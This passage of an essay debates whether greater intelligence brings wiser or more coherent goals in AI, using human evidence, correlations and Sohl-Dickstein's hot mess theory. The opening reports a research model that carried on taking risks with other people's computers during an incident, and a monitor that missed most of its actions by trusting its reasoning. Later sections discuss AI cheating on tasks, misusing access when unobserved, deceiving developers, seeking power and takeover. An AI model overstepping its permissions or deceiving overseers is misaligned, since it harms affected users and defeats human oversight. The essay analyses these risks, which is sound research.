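But the internal research model shows that being able to recognize flaws in one's thinking isn't enough. When Anthropic's researchers suggested that it had treated the evidence unfairly, it conceded at least part of the charge every time, and all of it in 60 percent of its answers. Yet it had carried on during the incident, when nobody was there to question it. To prevent such incidents, metacognition would have to operate without a prompt and be able to halt the work. Concern for others matters as well, because a model without it could judge its own uncertainty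 accurately and still take risks with other people's computers. Johnson and colleagues accept that most theories of wisdom include such concern.

A second AI added as a check can inherit the first one's bias. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the conclusion in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

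## Whether the human evidence undercuts one inference, both or neither

Many intelligent people judge well when asked a direct question and badly in the middle of a project, as Claude Mythos 5 does. Both camps treat such people as evidence about AI. Armstrong opens his defense of the orthogonality thesis with scientists whose ethics "have been all over the map". He counts Charles Darwin as very humanitarian and Isaac Newton as vindictive, and his examples of real evil include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. In a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski uses a human example against the pessimists. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft, so he sees no reason to assume that a brilliant machine would want to conquer the galaxy.

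The human evidence undercuts both inferences if they are meant as guarantees, but much less if they are meant as forecasts. A machine for which neither inference held could still be dangerous.

### What people can show about other minds

A single brilliant person who loses everything to an obvious swindler is enough to refute the claim that nobody can be highly intelligent without good judgment, but not the claim that good judgment arrives at some level of intelligence no human has reached. Similarly, someone who had only seen that water is liquid at 20, 50 and 90 degrees Celsius could not infer that it boils at 100.

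Human examples also can't refute a claim that is true by definition. A machine that resembled Cegłowski's roommate might not count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The examples matter only when someone calls a real system superintelligent in that sense because of its test scores.

Forecasts are more complicated. For someone with an IQ of 130, the weak correlations in the earlier sections left a large chance of being worse than average in wisdom or consistency. The same formula works for a person any number *k* of standard deviations above the average:

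$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{-kr}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right)$$

An IQ of 130 corresponds to a *k* of 2. The last column of the table is for a *k* of 20, which would be an IQ of 400. The correlations for wisdom and consistency are typical of the ranges given earlier.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Chance of being worse than average at an IQ of 130 | The same chance at an IQ of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
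| Wise reasoning | 0.2 | 34% | 0.002% |
| Consistent choices | 0.15 | 38% | 0.1% |
| Freedom from psychopathic traits | 0.07 | 44% | 8% |

If the human trends continued in a straight line, even these weak correlations would make a vastly more intelligent mind almost certainly wiser and more consistent than the average person. That would support both optimists and pessimists. Humans may differ too little in intelligence for its effects on character to show clearly, just as height predicts little about performance among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall.

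However, the last column is unreliable. Psychologists define IQ by comparing people with one another, so a score of 400 has no clear meaning. The causes of the correlations may not hold outside the human range either. Fear of prison, for example, would not restrain a machine that nobody could punish. Being wiser than the average person is also a weak qualification for holding power over everyone, and being more consistent than average is still far from maximizing expected utility. The correlations are therefore too weak a basis for either forecast outside the human range, but that weakness doesn't refute either one.

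Humans also have an evolutionary history that machines lack. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, this could support opposite conclusions. Every highly intelligent mind we know of evolved on Earth. Even if such minds usually have some sympathy for others, a mind with a different origin might lack it. But perhaps only evolution, or something very like it, can produce that much intelligence, in which case an equally intelligent machine would have that sympathy too. Dung takes the first possibility seriously, suggesting that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI even if they aren't in people.

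We learn a little more from finding that two traits don't always occur together in people than from finding that they do. Some intelligent people have poor judgment despite sharing an evolutionary history and a similar upbringing with people who have good judgment, so intelligence can't be enough to produce it. When people have both, something else must help, such as experience or a fear of embarrassment, and an AI might lack it. But an AI might have a better substitute, because engineers can train a model for judgment directly.

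### What it does to the optimist's arguments

The common-sense argument assumes that a very capable AI would understand what people want. Human evidence gives little reason to doubt this, because clever people who behave foolishly usually know what others want from them. The evidence does weaken the next step, from understanding to acting sensibly. If intelligence doesn't ensure sensible conduct in people, an optimist needs some other reason to expect it in a machine.

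Mitchell makes a stronger claim, that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment. People with psychopathic traits are a problem for this view, since on average they are nearly as intelligent as everyone else. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* replies that social instincts vary widely but no known human lacks them entirely, so it may still be impossible to understand social life without a trace of real social responsibility. That may be true, but a trace would not make a machine any safer, since someone with very little concern for others can still ruin other people's lives.

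These cases also can't show how a capable mind has to develop. A lawyer who loses all sympathy after a brain injury may still practice law, which shows that an adult mind can function without sympathy. But he may have needed it as a child to learn how people think. Railton's argument is about learning, so a dissociation in adults counts against it less than it first appears to.

Aaronson's 2023 essay *Why am I not terrified of AI?* gives the moral argument its most interesting support. Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science may care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead.

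The joke has an exact meaning in statistics. If we treat people's scores on two traits as two arrows, the correlation between the traits is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos\theta = r$$

Traits with no correlation are at right angles, or orthogonal. A correlation of 0.07 between intelligence and freedom from psychopathic traits gives an angle of 86 degrees. The usual estimates of the correlation between intelligence and wise reasoning, 0.1 to 0.3, give angles between 84 and 73 degrees. The human data therefore support a fairly large angle for both, and nearly a right angle for conscience.

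Aaronson's evidence is the Second World War, which he calls a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of the thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the more thoughtful people, while most Nazi professors were mediocrities who resented better scientists. But several of the scientists he lists on the Allied side were Jewish refugees, who had reason to oppose the Nazis whatever their moral insight, because the Nazis wanted to kill them. Armstrong can also cite Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics who became a committed Nazi. Both lists come from memory, and neither includes a count of the great scientists who had the chance to support a monstrous government and refused. The measured correlations, which are weak, are better evidence than either list.

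Aaronson also argues that education has improved humanity's goals as well as its abilities, by broadening our circles of empathy and helping to end slavery. This argument is about knowledge spreading over centuries, so it doesn't depend on differences in IQ, and it may be the better one for the optimist. A language model has certainly read more moral argument than any human, but education can only broaden empathy that already exists, and whether a machine starts with any depends on how people make it.

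None of these examples can refute the version of the moral argument that relies on internalism, because a strong internalist can deny that a wicked genius sincerely believes cruelty is wrong. But Dung showed that this reply works because internalism implies nothing about how the genius, or a machine like him, will behave.

### What it does to the pessimist's arguments

Human evidence counts against the strict claim that a sufficiently capable mind will maximize expected utility. Almost nobody in the choice experiments fitted the theory exactly, so human intelligence is not enough to make someone a perfect maximizer. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects more generally that no physical system can be a true maximizer, because the calculations required are impossible in practice. She calls machines that push toward goals without maximizing anything "pseudo-agents".

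Grace imagines a range of pseudo-agents that all try to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A thermostat is at one end. A cleverer pseudo-agent also controls the windows. The system at the far end renovates the house, pays for research and builds "a vast mining empire", all to control the temperature. Grace thinks humans are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. On this picture, the pessimist's argument requires only a machine far enough along the range, not a perfectly coherent one.

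In its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to the example of the roommate. MIRI agreed that humans aren't maximizers and took this as a hopeful sign that people could design AI with limited aims. But it argued that companies profit from systems that solve more kinds of problems, more quickly and reliably, and have no such incentive to build an AI that plays World of Warcraft perfectly and does nothing else. This is a good answer. The roommate could behave as he did because nobody had selected him for usefulness, whereas a company would soon retrain or replace an AI that behaved that way.

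MIRI also claims that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness", which is less convincing now. Developers train a language model on text and then reward it for good answers, instead of starting by writing down a utility function, and it isn't obvious whether maximization or laziness is easier to get this way.

Human evidence supports the weaker claim, that there is some pressure toward coherence, better than the stronger one, but only partly. People who lost money through inconsistent choices soon became more consistent. But shoppers who were consistent in the supermarket were no more consistent than others when tested in an experiment, so the improvement may not spread far beyond the situations that caused it.

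Grace points out that the pressure must have some finite strength, and that disaster must require some particular amount of goal-directedness. Nobody knows either figure. Attempts at self-correction can also fail. Her example is a mind that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that oranges seem better than pears when it compares them directly but worse when it compares them through apples and bananas, so it decides to like the two equally. If it still likes bananas and oranges equally, its preferences remain circular, because bananas are now as good as pears, pears are better than apples, and apples are better than bananas. Grace suspects that failed corrections like this are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

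### The case for treating both sides alike

If brilliant but wicked scientists count as evidence against the optimist, brilliant but aimless people count as evidence against the pessimist, because both have great intelligence but lack a trait that was supposed to come with it. The measurements don't favor either side much. Intelligence predicts consistent choices about as weakly as it predicts wise reasoning, and it predicts conscience even more weakly.

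It would also be unfair to call machines too alien to compare with humans only when the comparison is unwelcome. Aaronson says Yudkowsky could list at least 30 differences between AI and human nerds. If those differences make Albert Einstein's decency irrelevant to AI, they make Ishii's crimes irrelevant too.

This rule also applies to Cegłowski. He rejects the paperclip maximizer because he thinks complex minds probably have complex motivations, and he predicts that it would spend its time writing poems about paperclips. He may be right that it would have more than one interest, but the brilliant people whose lives are evidence of varied motives also show that those motives can be vile. As MIRI puts it, complex or unstable goals need not be "humane goals".

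### The case for treating them differently

The two sides need different amounts of support. The optimist's argument concludes that a superintelligence would not do grave harm, so good conduct has to be reliable. Suppose a thousand superintelligent systems exist, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of behaving well, independently of the others. The chance that at least one behaves badly is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

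A correlation between capability and decency would therefore not be enough, even if most capable minds were decent. In practice, the systems might be copies of one model, so they would probably all be good or all be bad. Well-behaved systems might also be able to stop a bad one. But anyone who relies on those protections is no longer relying on capability alone.

Some pessimists, by contrast, need only show that bad conduct is possible. For them, one wicked person is better evidence than a table of correlations, since Armstrong argues that an AI could have any goal that a human has ever had. Armstrong also drops the assumption that an agent has a clear, separate utility function, because neural networks and humans don't seem to have one. His warning would therefore still apply if advanced AI turned out to be thoroughly incoherent. Evidence that such AI is sometimes cruel would be enough to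 refute the optimist's guarantee.

The asymmetry disappears when a pessimist predicts disaster with near-certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the book's title expresses complete certainty but say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. This claim covers nearly every case, so it requires bad conduct to be as dependable as the good conduct the optimist counts on.

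*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that people slide without noticing between three claims: that intelligence could go with almost any motive, that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and that unfriendly AI is almost certain. The word "orthogonality" makes the slide easier because it suggests no correlation at all. In a small online poll, 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. When the essay's writer reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible, so the confusion may be smaller than the first poll suggests.

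*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out what a forecast of extinction has to establish. An AI doesn't need anger, ambition or dislike of people to seek power, because power can help with many objectives. But to show that a particular system will seek power, a pessimist needs evidence about how it behaves, what it can do, what opportunities it has and what safeguards surround it. The pessimist also has to explain why those safeguards would fail and why nobody could survive or recover.

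Sohl-Dickstein considers this kind of disaster about as likely as any other specific prediction that depends on a chain of untested assumptions. If a disaster has five requirements, each with a 90 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones have been, the chance that all five are met is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. That would still be terrifying, but it isn't near-certainty. The pessimist can reply that the later requirements are more likely to be met than they seem, since an AI able to defeat one safeguard could probably defeat the next, and that there may be several routes to the same disaster. Both replies are reasonable, but a brilliant scientist's bad character isn't evidence for either.

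An optimist can also give up the guarantee without agreeing with Yudkowsky. Aaronson did so in 2023. He estimated about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and he thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

### Whether incoherence would disappear while bad goals remained

Pessimists have a good reason to say that the human examples weaken the optimists' inference more than their own. Incoherence harms an agent by its own standards, so something will tend to correct it, but a bad goal doesn't look bad to the agent that has it. Training, competition and self-modification might therefore turn the aimless roommate into an efficient worker without changing the wicked scientist's goals.

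This is most convincing for self-modification. An AI that keeps undoing its own work has a reason to settle the conflict, but no similar reason to become kinder. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that people may do something like this when they form organizations with a mission. A famine charity and a drug cartel can both be more single-minded than most of their members, so becoming more coherent doesn't require becoming morally better.

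But resolving a conflict can change what an agent pursues. An AI that has learned both concern for its users and a habit of cheating on its tasks might become more coherent by dropping either one. Greater coherence would make the result worse if the AI kept the habit, but would make a good result more secure if it kept the concern. The pessimist therefore needs some reason to expect the AI to keep cheating and lose its concern for users.

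Developers can reward good conduct as well as success, so training can correct more than incoherence. But it mainly removes faults that graders can see. A model that forgets its task halfway through gets a low score, while one that would misuse its access only when unobserved may get a high one. Most incoherence on long tasks is visible to graders, which gives the pessimist some support. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* asks how capable agents could be growing less coherent when the industry is so eager to improve on a benchmark that rewards staying on task for longer.

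Progress on such a benchmark is good evidence that training can keep a model on a task for longer. It doesn't show that the model has one goal across all its tasks, or that its goals are bad. If they are bad, developers may still find them and correct them by retraining the model.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that competition affects goals too, because some goals have a "systematic Darwinian advantage" when agents compete and improve themselves. An agent that values intelligence, keeping its options open and understanding the world will tend to outlast one that values paperclips. If so, the winning goals still need not include kindness to humans, and the pessimist can keep the worry while giving up the claim that goals can vary freely.

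Competition among companies that sell AI to customers might also stop well short of producing maximizers. Grace observes that employers often prefer workers who predictably follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If more single-minded systems are harder to direct safely, buyers have a reason to want less single-minded ones. She expects the market to favor more single-mindedness than would be good for society, because some of the harm falls on outsiders, but she sees no reason to think it will favor a very high degree.

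Competition can even produce waste. Sohl-Dickstein mentions the huge claws of male fiddler crabs and the tails of peacocks, which help one male beat another to a mate while leaving the species as a whole worse off. AI companies could compete in a similar way if customers chose the model that gave the most impressive demonstration. The winning models would get better at demonstrations, but the rest of their behavior might stay as muddled as before.

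### How much danger remains without coherence

A machine could fail to become a coherent maximizer and still get better at reaching its goals. By Sohl-Dickstein's rule, effective capability is total capability multiplied by the share that the system applies coherently. Suppose capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent share falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Effective capability then goes from

$$10 \times 0.8 = 8 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 100 \times 0.3 = 30$$

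The system has become much less coherent but nearly four times as effective. A tenfold gain in capability would leave it no more effective than before only if the coherent share fell to 0.08. The hot mess theory is therefore reassuring only if coherence falls faster than capability rises.

In the example, the capability that the system applies incoherently also grows, from 2 to 70. If some of it goes into purposeless actions that still affect the world, the potential for accidents has grown much faster than the potential for deliberate harm.

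The rule is rough, though, and it can exaggerate the danger from plots that take a long time. A coherent share of 0.3 might mean that an AI puts 30 percent of its effort into one project every day, or that it works on the project three days out of ten and undermines it on the others. In the second case, the AI could be much less than 30 percent as dangerous as a fully coherent one. If taking over the world required months of secrecy, even rare lapses could ruin the plan, though a harmful act that takes an afternoon would not need such consistency.

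Critics of the hot mess theory often point to humanity. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* accepts that humans sabotage themselves but observes that they still control the Earth and the fate of gorillas and trees, even though trees don't sabotage themselves at all. The commenter finds incoherence more worrying because they think it would make a superintelligence harder to align with human wishes.

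Another critic would ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings, rather than how coherent it is. People may be incoherent, but they build helicopters and roads, which would hardly appear by chance. On this view, too much influence in a direction that people didn't choose is deadly whether or not the system is consistent in other ways. The United States Congress is a related example. The judges in Sohl-Dickstein's survey ranked it as one of the less coherent institutions, but it still passes laws that bind hundreds of millions of people.

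Influence is the better thing to measure because it causes the harm. But coherence still matters, because it helps determine how much influence a system can gain. A Congress that repealed every law the day after passing it, for example, would have little influence. Sohl-Dickstein's proposal to measure effective capability by experiment would partly address both concerns. It would show what a system can bring about given its inconsistencies, without requiring an estimate of how much of its capability is coherent.

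The comparison with gorillas also suggests that serious harm can happen without an accident or a grand plan. People endangered gorillas by clearing forests for farms, digging mines and hunting for meat. Each of these projects made sense to the people involved, and endangering gorillas was never humanity's goal. Grace describes a future in which some AI systems try to make Walmart profitable, others direct traffic and others help a political party win elections. None of them has the goal of controlling the universe, and the world looks much like today's. She presents this future as fairly hopeful, but a world full of limited and competent projects can still go very badly for bystanders with little influence. People would have one large advantage over gorillas, since at the start the systems would be working for them and under their laws.

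### Accidents and deliberate pursuit

Sohl-Dickstein compares the harm that an incoherent AI might do to industrial accidents or misinformation, and associates existential risk only with an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly attributes catastrophic risk to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". It studies systems whose objectives score outcomes, as opposed to systems that learn to imitate people. With so many possible strategies, a capable enough system may find an extreme one that scores well and that nobody thought to rule out. The paper concludes that avoiding catastrophe with such an objective requires limiting what the AI can do.

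An accident can kill a great many people. It differs from a plan mainly in what happens afterward, because an AI carrying out a plan can adapt to the rescue. Suppose the factory AI from earlier sections misreads a gauge and releases a cloud of chlorine. The workers can close the valve, and nothing in the AI's mistake will make it open another one. If it instead released the gas because the workers were getting in the way of production, it might respond to the closed valve by disabling the alarms, locking the doors or waiting until the night shift.

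This difference matters most for extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that a disaster is permanent only if it overcomes every remaining chance of survival and repair. An AI that opposes repair is much more likely to cause such a disaster than a series of unrelated blunders is. Still, if an AI with poor judgment controlled weapons or dangerous pathogens, a single blunder could be enormous and might leave few people to repair the damage.

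Sohl-Dickstein says one advantage of incoherence is that it is less likely to surprise people. A coherent AI with a hidden goal might cooperate until it turned on people, while incoherence should be obvious at every stage of development. The incidents of 2026 make this less comforting, because the models' bad judgment surprised their makers and appeared during long tasks in which the models were otherwise highly competent.

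Better judgment might not reduce accidents either, if people respond by handing more work to AIs. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives several reasons for risk to rise with capability. Some apply mainly to an AI that strategically deceives its developers, which takes a good deal of coherence. But one applies to any AI: more capable systems will do more of the world's work, with wider permissions and fewer people checking it.

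Suppose the factory AI makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 1 percent of them seriously wrong. A manager catches nine of the ten mistakes, so one gets through. A few years later, a successor makes 100,000 decisions a week and gets only 0.1 percent seriously wrong. It is so dependable that nobody checks its work, and all 100 of its serious mistakes get through each week. It therefore causes a hundred times as many accidents as the first AI, even though its judgment is ten times better.
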